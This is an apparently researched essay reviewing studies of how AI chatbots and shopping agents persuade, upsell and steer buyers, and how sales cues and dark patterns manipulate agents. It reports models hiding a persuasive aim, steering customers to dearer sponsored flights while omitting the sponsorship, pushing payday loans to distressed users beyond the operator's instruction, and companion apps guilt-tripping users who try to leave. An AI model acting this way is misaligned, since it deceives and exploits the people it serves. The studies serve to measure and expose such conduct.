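Showing people a chatbot's instructions may reduce its influence more than labeling it as AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's (2026) *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points in a group that also read the chatbot's actual instructions,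 including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

The bookshop warning also revealed that the chatbot would promote certain products, so disclosing an intention to persuade may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned how the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it was instructed to conceal this. They could also draw on their own opinions about the policy, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions. The fuller disclosure might therefore help shoppers less than it helped participants in a political argument.

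### Playing down the other books

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three AI models check every book description for eleven persuasion techniques. They counted a technique only when all three agreed, and the results closely matched human coders' results on a smaller sample.

When the models had plain instructions to persuade, they used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes (65 points) and added plausible praise that the catalogue did not support (43 points). Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare (3 points). The models more often gave the other books caveats or warnings (55 points) and flat, minimal descriptions (42 points). On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored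 one.

Caveats about unsponsored books were the best predictor of whether a reader chose a sponsored one. All else being equal, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the model added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for describing unsponsored books flatly and 12 points for linking sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Superlatives and emotional language did not significantly predict the reader's choice.

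These are correlations, because the models chose their techniques as each conversation developed. A reader who already preferred the sponsored book might have said something about the alternatives that led the model to add a caveat. The result for praise is particularly hard to interpret because the models praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, leaving very few without praise for comparison. Praise may have had a large effect that this analysis could not detect.

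If caveats do cause people to switch, shoppers will find this kind of steering hard to spot. Suppose an assistant truthfully warns that an unsponsored thriller starts slowly, but doesn't mention that the sponsored thriller starts just as slowly. To notice the steering, a shopper would have to know both books already, and a shopper who did would have little need for the advice. A "Sponsored" label on the second book doesn't help much, because the steering is in what the assistant says about the first.

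### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants in each condition kept the book, and the differences were not significant. Participants who talked to a persuasive model therefore seem to have valued their choices about as much as those who used the search engine. The data are compatible with a keep rate up to about five percentage points lower with the persuasive model, but not much lower than that. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction.

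That claim is probably too strong. In every condition, most people preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have been very attached to their choice. A simpler explanation is that several of the suggested books would have suited each reader about equally well. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so readers lost little by being steered to one. A real sponsor might pay to promote a book because it is more expensive, or because few people choose it without help.

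Taking the dollar instead of keeping the book is also somewhat like deciding not to buy, so the choice is a rough test of whether chatbots induce people to buy. Salvi and colleagues predicted that people who used a chatbot would be more likely to keep their book, but they found no significant increase.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points in the chat that only put sponsored books first. It also fell by 1.2 points among search users, but that change could be due to chance. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept a book after talking to the openly persuasive model, 26 now took the dollar. Five other people switched from the dollar to the book.

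This second decision resembles asking people whether they would reject a purchase on reflection, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it. But they decided again within minutes, so an urge had little time to pass. Some may have taken the dollar because they resented the trick, even if they still wanted the book. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout. Either they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels, or they were reacting to its description of the experiment as a study of manipulation.

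### Index funds and T-shirts

The bookshop experiments could not show whether an assistant can talk people into a bad choice, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice with a clearly right answer. The two funds on offer tracked the same fictional share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%.

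For someone who pays in 50 units each period, fund A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and fund B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before any growth. The index then multiplies both figures by the same amount, so fund A is better whatever the market does. For someone who pays in 100, fund A leaves 89.2 and fund B leaves 91.2, so fund B is better.

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote the better fund and fell to 34.4% with one instructed to promote the worse fund. The chatbot's model, GPT-5 mini, had identified the better fund 99% of the time when simply asked to, so it evidently could tell which fund was better and argued for the worse one because of its instructions.

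Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, had less influence than the chatbot. With their advice, 80.1% of investors chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it, and 48.8% did when the adviser promoted the other. Most advisers were ordinary participants. A smaller group who worked as financial advisers were more persuasive, but less so than the chatbot.

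Disclosure made no detectable difference here either. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice. The chatbot steered them about as much as before, with 90.0% and 35.2% choosing the better fund. However, they did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for the bias. They also had little to lose, since under the payment formula, choosing the worse fund would have cost someone who paid in 50 units each period about three pence on average.

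Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group searched in the usual way. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more on average, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more than the search group. One chatbot asked a participant who wanted a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more" in something of better quality.

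Zac and Gal found that the more expensive clothes had no better customer ratings, though ratings are a rough guide to quality. Participants who used a chatbot reported less trust and found the task harder than those who searched, so liking the assistant does not explain why they spent more. Everyone was shopping for an item of clothing, so the result mainly concerns how much they paid, not whether they would have bought anything.

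Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the brands people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour best-sellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to favour these brands, so the preference is not steering in itself, although it also costs shoppers money.

Evidence from everyday use concerns recommendations in general, not paid promotion. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for the company Scrunch AI, matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to records of their web browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, the share who searched Google for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points compared with similar earlier periods. Visits to the brand's own website rose by 2.4 points and visits to its pages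 at retailers by 1.0 point. The increases were smaller for brands that an assistant mentioned only in passing, at 1.8, 1.1 and 0.3 points respectively.

These effects are far smaller than those in the bookshop, where everybody had come to choose a book and did so within minutes. They also cover only page visits, so they do not show how many people bought anything.

### From the bookshop to ChatGPT

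The bookshop result of 61.2% might not hold in real shops. Participants chose a free book in a single session, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books online. Someone spending $900 on a laptop would probably read reviews and compare prices elsewhere. People who used the same assistant for months might learn to distrust it or come to rely on it more. A real advertiser could also have more influence, because it would promote the book to the readers most likely to want it instead of leaving this to chance.

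The models in the persuasion conditions also had explicit instructions to promote certain books, so those conditions don't show whether a model would favour a product when told only that it is sponsored. In ChatGPT, advertisements appear below the answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chooses which advertisements to show each person based on the topic of the conversation, their past chats and their responses to earlier advertisements. If advertisements don't influence the answers, as OpenAI says, this advertising is more like the bookshop conditions in which sponsored books were only listed first, which produced little steering.

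The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI has been testing are closer to the persuasion conditions, because the sponsor has an obvious interest in what the agent recommends. People who have just clicked on an advertisement have good reason to expect a sales pitch, which may put them on their guard. But readers in the bookshop experiment were also warned, and they still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chat users whose model did not try to persuade them.

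## Interruptions, upselling and extra purchases

The bookshop models had explicit instructions to persuade. A real operator might write something milder, such as a request to favour its partners, and many of its customers will already know what they want. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models under a mild instruction like this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. The researchers wrote the customers' messages themselves, so the results show what models recommend, not what people buy.

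### A flight at twice the price

In the main experiment, the model worked as an assistant on a flight booking site, and a customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines. Depending on the version, it instructed the model to prioritise displaying their flights, instructed it to guide customers towards them, or cited company guidelines that recommended favouring them. The model then received two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, a difference of at least $500.

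In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reported in June that all but eight did, or 15 of the 23. A revision of the paper could explain the difference, or Shopifreaks may have confused two results, because in the April version eight models still recommended the more expensive flight to poorer customers more than half the time.

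Some prompts described well-off customers, such as a neurosurgeon or a law firm's senior attorney, flying out for a concert or a holiday. Others described poorer customers, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent, with an urgent problem. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of the well-off customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points but did not clearly change the rate for poorer ones. Results also varied widely between models. Grok-4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight to 80% of the poorer customers, while Claude 4.5 Opus, when it reasoned at length, never recommended it to the well-off ones.

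To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues added two facts to the prompts: the customer's total wealth, *w*, and the commission rate, *r*, that the site would earn on a sponsored ticket. They then fitted an equation to each model's choices. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × (c₂ − c₁) / w + γ × r × c₁

where p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, c₁ is that flight's price and c₂ is the price of the other one. The first term, α, is the model's general leaning towards sponsors. If β is positive, the model holds back when the extra cost is large compared with the customer's wealth. An extra $750 is 75% of everything a person with $1,000 owns, but only 0.75% for someone with $100,000. If γ is positive, the model recommends the sponsored flight more often as the site's commission grows.

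Most models strongly favoured sponsors and took some account of the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues, who repeated the experiments in May with 12 models, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The customer got little for the extra money, so the model was recommending a worse deal to people because they could afford it. Considering wealth would be sensible if the more expensive flight were more comfortable or much quicker.

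The models sometimes recommended the more expensive flight even to customers who could not afford it. They did so 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

An operator can try to correct this with another instruction, but the results vary. Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, only in the site's, or equally in both. Most models shifted only partly in the intended direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after any of these instructions, and often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. In Maier and colleagues' version, the customer-only instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

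Maier and colleagues found that, overall, ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53%. Asking for a comparison table first nearly eliminated these recommendations.

### Interrupting a customer who has chosen

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen and named the cheaper, unsponsored airline, so the model only had to help with the booking. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply made that flight sound better than the one the customer had asked for, and whether it left out the price or the sponsorship.

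The table gives results for seven of the models. Each range covers both kinds of customer, and includes results with and without reasoning where Wu and colleagues tested both settings. The last three columns cover only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Raised the sponsored flight | Made it sound better | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
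| Grok-4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56–90% | 16–55% | 3–27% | 39–52% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 31–94% | 11–19% | 6–47% | 74–96% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 31–99% | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |

(For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives lower interruption rates, 28% and 50%, than its table does.)

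Across all the models that Wu and colleagues checked for omissions, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. A careful customer would therefore usually have seen that the suggested flight cost about twice as much, but not why the assistant had mentioned it. The models that praised the sponsored flight most often were not always the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Grok-4.1 Fast nearly always praised the flight but disclosed the sponsorship more than half the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did either.

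An interruption can be useful, for example if it tells a customer who is about to pay $650 that an equally good flight costs $550. In this experiment, the alternative was always much more expensive, so the customer had little reason to want to know about it. But Wu and colleagues compared the interruption rates with zero, not with the rates for the same models without sponsors. The prompt listed both flights, and a helpful model might sometimes mention the second one for completeness, so some of the interruptions may have had nothing to do with sponsorship.

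Interruption rates were also harder to reproduce than the main result. Maier and colleagues found that their ten open models brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time and didn't say it was sponsored in 72% of those replies. For the two OpenAI models together, the figures were 45% and 69%. GPT-4o's interruption rate of 79% fell within the range Wu and colleagues measured in the original study, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 11%, compared with 73 to 86% in the original. The two teams used different numbers of trials, and Maier and colleagues had to correct several errors in their own first attempt, but neither fact obviously explains such a large gap.

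Both flight experiments are about steering, since the customer buys one ticket to Mumbai whatever the assistant recommends.

### Offers to people who were not shopping

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing inducement in two further experiments with people who had not asked to buy anything. In the first, a student wanted help with a maths problem. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to promote three study services, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

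All ten models tried to solve the problem themselves, which left the student with little need for a study service. Grok-4.1 Fast still promoted one in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick never did. Maier and colleagues found an average of 68% for their open models, 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% for GPT-4o. These offers went beyond the operator's instruction, which allowed promotion only when the user needed it.

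The second experiment used the same instruction, but the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost, often to people with poor credit. The user was short of money and asked what to do. In one version, the rent was due in a few days. In others, the user could not pay for a younger brother's insulin or had just gambled away their life savings.

Nine of the ten models recommended the sponsored lenders in more than 60% of replies, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% in some conditions. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in no more than 1% of replies, so a model can follow a sponsorship instruction in other settings and still decline to promote a harmful product. Maier and colleagues counted promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from their open models and in all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models.

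Maier and colleagues probably counted somewhat too many promotions. They searched each reply for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so advice to avoid payday loans would have counted as a promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the error rate below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if they found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Most replies would still contain a promotion at that error rate.

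A payday loan is a clearer case of exploitation than an expensive flight. The borrower feels relief immediately and pays later, as in the earlier model of present bias, and an assistant that names a lender can make borrowing feel like the obvious next step. But nobody in this experiment actually needed money for rent, and the experiment cannot show how many people would take the loan. The models in both studies are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

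### Why people who use an assistant buy more

Retailers' sales records ought to show whether assistants lead people to buy more. Amazon said in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus, its assistant at the time, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that Rufus was on course to bring in more than $10 billion a year in additional sales. Walmart said in February 2026 that people who used its assistant, Sparky, placed orders about 35% larger than other customers did. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

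As with one-click payment, though, the people who use an assistant may be those who already plan to buy. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop, of whom 300 will buy whatever happens and 700 will buy nothing. Of the buyers, 60% consult the assistant, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Ready to buy | Not buying | Total | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the assistant | 180 | 140 | 320 | 56% |
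| Do not consult it | 120 | 560 | 680 | 18% |

The assistant's users buy about three times as often as everyone else (56 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.1), but the assistant has not caused any purchases.

Much less selection than this could produce a gap like Amazon's. If only a third of the ready buyers and still 20% of the other shoppers consult the assistant, 100 of its 240 users buy (42%), compared with 200 of the 760 non-users (26%). Users are then 58% more likely to buy. A shop might therefore see Amazon's 60% figure even if its assistant had no effect, though this does not prove that Rufus had none.

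Evidence from the travel site Ctrip suggests that people who use AI assistants differ greatly from those who don't. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million Ctrip customers, about 6% of whom had tried the site's assistant, Wendao. Those who had tried it spent more than twice as long logged in as the others (797 minutes compared with 355) and searched more than twice as often (150 times compared with 67). Customers in the highest loyalty tier were nearly three times as likely to have tried it as those in a low tier. Some of this may be because people who open the app more often also see the assistant's icon more often.

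Among planning episodes that included a chat, 43% ended in an order when people went back and forth between chatting and searching for hotels, compared with 18% when they only chatted. Comparing chat users with other customers would therefore partly mean comparing serious trip planners with casual visitors. The typical chat came about halfway through the episode and the typical order came near the end, so many people were using Wendao to explore well before the moment of decision.

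Amazon described the $10 billion in sales it attributed to Rufus as incremental, meaning it would not have made them without Rufus. It did not explain the calculation when it announced the figure. Even a correct figure could include purchases that customers would otherwise have made at another shop.

### What happens when a shop adds a chatbot

Randomising access to the assistant removes the selection problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven such experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. The most relevant one ran for two months in 2023 and involved 44,614 customers who had a question before buying. Two thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable, the retailer's normal practice for these questions.

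In the group without service, about 60 of every 1,000 customers bought something. With the chatbot, about 13 more per 1,000 did, an increase of 21.7%. Total spending rose by 16.3%, and the average value of a purchase did not change significantly. If the chatbot deterred no one from buying, about 18% of the buyers in its group would not otherwise have bought from the retailer during the experiment. This is the best available evidence that a conversational assistant can cause additional purchases, at least from the shop that runs it.

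The comparison favors the chatbot, because customers who are told that nobody can help may leave in annoyance. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot with human help available spent 11.5% more than customers served only by humans, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from getting the question answered, whether by a person or a chatbot.

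People who ask about a product are already considering it, so they may have wanted many of the extra purchases. A customer who learns that a charger fits her phone, for example, has good reason to buy it. Fang and colleagues found no signs of regret in returns or reviews. Returns did not increase significantly, and reviews of products bought with the chatbot's help were, if anything, slightly better. But the average purchase was only about $27, and people may not bother to send cheap goods back to a foreign seller. The researchers also could not read the conversations, so they could not tell how much the chatbot was informing customers and how much it was persuading them to buy. One of the researchers worked for the retailer at the time, and two others were its consultants.

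Two of the other experiments help separate these explanations. In one, AI improved the translation of search terms typed in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, and spending rose by 2.9%. The system made no sales pitch and only helped people find what they were looking for, so extra sales are weak evidence that shoppers were pressured.

The other study tested messages sent to customers' phones, which can reach people who had no plans to shop. More than 13 million customers got either staff-written messages or a mix of staff-written and AI-written ones. About 160 of every 100,000 customers in the first group bought something, and the second group had about five more buyers per 100,000. Only 40% of the second group got AI-written messages, so the effect of receiving one was probably larger. Total spending did not rise significantly, and returns fell by 11.4%. The AI messages appear to have induced a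 few purchases without leaving buyers less satisfied. However, since both groups got messages, the study did not measure how many purchases the messages caused altogether.

Across the experiments, newer and less active customers responded most. Fang and colleagues say these customers benefited most, which is likely if they had trouble finding or understanding products. But inexperienced customers may also be easier to persuade, and the sales data fit both explanations.

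None of the experiments measured what customers spent elsewhere, so some of the extra sales may have replaced purchases at other shops. In the bookshop experiments, where people could take a dollar instead of their book, chatbots did not clearly increase the share who kept the book.

### Dearer versions and added extras

Upselling covers two practices that affect buyers differently. A shop assistant who persuades a customer to choose better headphones is steering the customer's choice, while one who persuades them to add a case they had not thought of is inducing a small extra purchase. Both usually happen after the customer has decided to buy something.

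Speech seems to make upselling easier. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) gave students a small sum of real money and let them buy a coffee for $1.50 or a coffee with a doughnut or cookie for $2.75. (Students in Hong Kong saw similar prices in local currency.) Of those who heard the offer from a voice assistant, 74.1% added the snack, compared with 60.0% of those who read the same words on a web page. The difference was just short of statistical significance. But in a second experiment, designed to give choices real consequences, 44.4% of voice users paid more for faster delivery, compared with 30.0% of web users. Results were similar for several hypothetical choices.

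Park and colleagues attribute this to how much people can keep in mind. Shoppers have to remember spoken prices to compare them, which takes effort, whereas prices on a screen stay visible. Features such as "next-day delivery" or "front row" sound attractive without any arithmetic. In one experiment, participants chose between two boxes of chocolates and then answered questions about prices and flavours. The voice group got an average of 1.35 price questions right, compared with 2.47 for the web group, but the two groups did equally well on flavours.

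A text chatbot with the same script had no such effect. When people ordered an imaginary iPad, 23.8% of those using the chatbot chose faster delivery, compared with 23.2% of those using the web page and 51.9% of the voice group. Conversation alone therefore did not lead people to spend more. However, the scripted chatbot could not answer an objection or mention something the customer had said earlier. Zac and Gal's participants did spend more when they shopped by text with ChatGPT or Gemini, which chose the products as well as describing them.

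Records from a video rental service fit the laboratory results. Park and colleagues compared the spending of 15,585 households in the six months before and after they started using a voice assistant with their televisions. Households chose more expensive films, raising the average price of a rental by 21.8%, while the number of rentals fell by 3.2%. The study had no comparison group, and households may have started using the assistant when their tastes or equipment changed, so the assistant may not have caused all of this.

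### Choosing the moment

An assistant could also influence impulse purchases by choosing when to make an offer. In the earlier jacket example, the shopper buys if placing the order brings an immediate reward worth more than 7. Suppose the reward is worth 4 on an ordinary evening and 10 on a bad one, when shopping is a welcome distraction, and one evening in five is bad. A shop that suggests the jacket on a random evening makes the sale 20% of the time. An assistant that waited until the shopper's messages revealed a bad evening would make the sale every time, at the same price.

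Memory would make such timing easier. If a user has said that she shops when she is lonely, or that she always gives in after the third suggestion, a system with access to old conversations could use this. It would only need to learn which offers had led to purchases, so this could happen without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The assistant could also use the same memory to judge when to keep quiet.

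These possibilities are largely untested. In *Talking Shoppers Into Buying?*, Luo and Yazdanmehr list several as questions for research on assistants such as Rufus, offering hypotheses but no results. They ask whether a suggestion works better early or late in a conversation, whether sympathetic suggestions make a frustrated user more willing to buy, and whether a model can detect hesitation from slow replies or repeated browsing and use it to close a sale.

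*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) describes an experiment on tone in which 282 people used a travel-planning chatbot. An American start-up had instructed the chatbot to be enthusiastic, to be neutral, or to use no particular tone. People wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version. The study also found links between the language used and purchases, but the researchers randomised only the tone, so those links do not show that particular wording made anyone buy.

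The clearest evidence on emotional pressure comes from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of these with manipulative messages, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though physically holding them back.

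De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This resembles the gap between urge and reflection in impulse buying, since the tactic keeps people from leaving without giving them anything they value more.

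Like a companion app user saying goodbye, a shopper who types "I'll leave it for now" is trying to leave, and an assistant could try to make them feel guilty or hint at a better offer. But people may resist much harder when giving in would cost them $60 than when it only means typing a few more messages. Shoppers are also less attached to a shop's assistant than many users are to a companion. The tactics carried a commercial risk too, because people who recognised the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the companion app. A shop that depends on returning customers might therefore avoid these tactics, while one that expects to sell to each person once has less to lose.

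No published experiment appears to have varied a shopping assistant's timing, use of memory or emotional appeals and then counted what people bought. None appears to have followed buyers long enough to learn whether they regretted their purchases. The companies that run the assistants could do both, since they already have records of the conversations and, in many cases, the orders and returns.

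## Agents that buy alone and the sales cues that move them

Sales tactics aimed at impulse should have little effect on a buying agent. The shopper in the jacket example ordered only for the immediate thrill of placing the order. An agent gets no such thrill, and it doesn't shop out of boredom or loneliness. If sales cues work only by creating an urge, a countdown timer should not affect an agent.

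Researchers have tested shopping agents by showing them the sales cues that shops show people. In nearly all the tests, the agent is already instructed to buy something, so a cue that changes which product it chooses is steering. It is inducement when the agent also pays for something the user never requested, such as a donation or a warranty.

### One sentence added to a product page

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that edits web pages before an agent sees them. In a simulated shop, each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and was told to add the best one to the cart. In some trials, ABxLab inserted a sentence under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a notice that the product was available only for the next hour. The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude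 Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with ten such sentences in more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each.

When the two products differed a little in price and rating, an added sentence shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. It shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points, GPT-4o's by 30.7 and GPT-5's by 13.4. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every factor they tested, but in their figures for sales cues, nine of the 17 models shifted less than people did.

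Some of those nine relied heavily on ratings or viewing order instead. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it had viewed first. An agent told only to pick the best product can reasonably follow ratings, but not tab order.

The researchers then made the two products equal in both price and rating. The added sentence now shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62.1 points and GPT-5's by 53.3. Averaged across the models, each of the ten sentences had a detectable effect, including the one-hour notice. The strongest was a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, followed by a two-for-one offer and the best-seller claim. No people took part in this version, and an agent that lets a cue break a tie does its user little harm.

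More capable models were not consistently better at resisting sales cues. When products tied on price and rating, the shift grew from 11.7 points for GPT-5 Nano to 25.2 for GPT-5 Mini and 53.3 for the full GPT-5. But when price and rating differed, GPT-5's shift was 13.4 points, less than half the older GPT-4.1's 30.0.

An earlier experiment also found that scarcity notices mattered mainly in ties. *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025) tested OpenAI's early browsing agent, Operator, by having it choose among four pencils about 200 times for each cue. A "Buy Now" button nearly tripled the odds that Operator would choose a pencil, and a popularity notice more than doubled them, but a scarcity notice had no detectable effect. When two pencils tied for best, Operator chose the one with the cue in 16 of 20 trials for each of the three cues. A popularity notice could also lead it to choose a slightly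 more expensive pencil, which suggests that auditors could measure a cue's influence by how much more an agent will pay.

### Pressure that agents ignore and boxes they leave ticked

Many dark patterns do not praise a product. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 small websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. Four agents combined a general model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser. The other two were Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use.

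All six agents avoided the urgency, scarcity, popularity and shaming messages, but often showed no sign of recognising them. GPT-4o avoided one emotional sales message and explained its choice as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". A shop could easily have steered the same agent, perhaps, by listing its promoted item first.

The four Browser Use agents did much worse with designs that required them to undo something. None of them unticked a box that shared the user's information, even though Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noted in their reasoning that it was already ticked. On another site, which slipped a duplicate item into the cart, Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate and checked out anyway. The user pays for an unwanted second item even though no urge to buy was involved.

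The 22 people in the study had similar weaknesses. Working alone, all of them resisted the urgency message, but only a third dealt with the ticked box. When they instead supervised Operator by watching recordings they could stop, they avoided ten of the 16 designs more often, four equally often and two less often. Each comparison involves only about 11 people per group.

Guo and colleagues, whose 29 shoppers mostly assumed that the inserted dark patterns came from the websites, also tested five agents on SusBench, their full set of 313 tasks. The agents, which used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, avoided the dark patterns between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for people. The researchers found no significant overall difference. An agent using GPT-5 scored highest, but its lead was too small to show that more capable models avoid dark patterns more often.

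The type of input an agent received mattered more for some designs than for others. Agents that read the page's code as well as a screenshot avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 65.5% for agents that had only screenshots, probably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to spot. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, apparently because the other agents' software sometimes separated the button from the word "Advertisement" above it.

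### Much worse results for agents

*DECEPTICON* includes 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Its six agents used GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The dark patterns on the generated sites worked on these agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time. Each generated site also had a version without the dark pattern, and the agents completed nearly every task on those versions.

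The table shows how often three kinds of design worked in SusBench and on *DECEPTICON*'s generated sites. Each range runs from the most resistant agent to the least resistant. *DECEPTICON*'s figures for extras also include hidden fees.

| Design | People, SusBench | Agents, SusBench | People, *DECEPTICON* | Agents, *DECEPTICON* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra added or ticked in advance | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
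| Popularity claim | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Urgency or scarcity message | not tested | not tested | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |

The two studies had similar results for extras but not for popularity claims, possibly because their tasks differed. In SusBench, a popularity claim could promote something separate from the task, such as a free trial, which an agent could ignore and still do its job. *DECEPTICON* included open requests, such as to buy "the best Air Fryer", where a sales cue could affect which product the agent chose.

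*DECEPTICON* also tested each generated site on an agent and used the results to make the dark patterns harder to avoid, which probably raised the agents' failure rates. On the 100 tasks that used saved real sites, the patterns worked on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time and on people 33.4% of the time. Only four of these tasks involved urgency.

Greater capability seemed to make agents more vulnerable. Dark patterns succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL and 73.7% of the time against the largest. Longer reasoning raised their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37.6% to 71.2%, but made no clear difference for o3.

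Part of this increase may come from weak agents getting lost, because an agent that never reaches the checkout cannot leave an unwanted extra in the cart. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and the dark pattern worked in 38.5% of its attempts. Even if the two never overlapped, about half of its attempts ended in neither.

### Results on newer models

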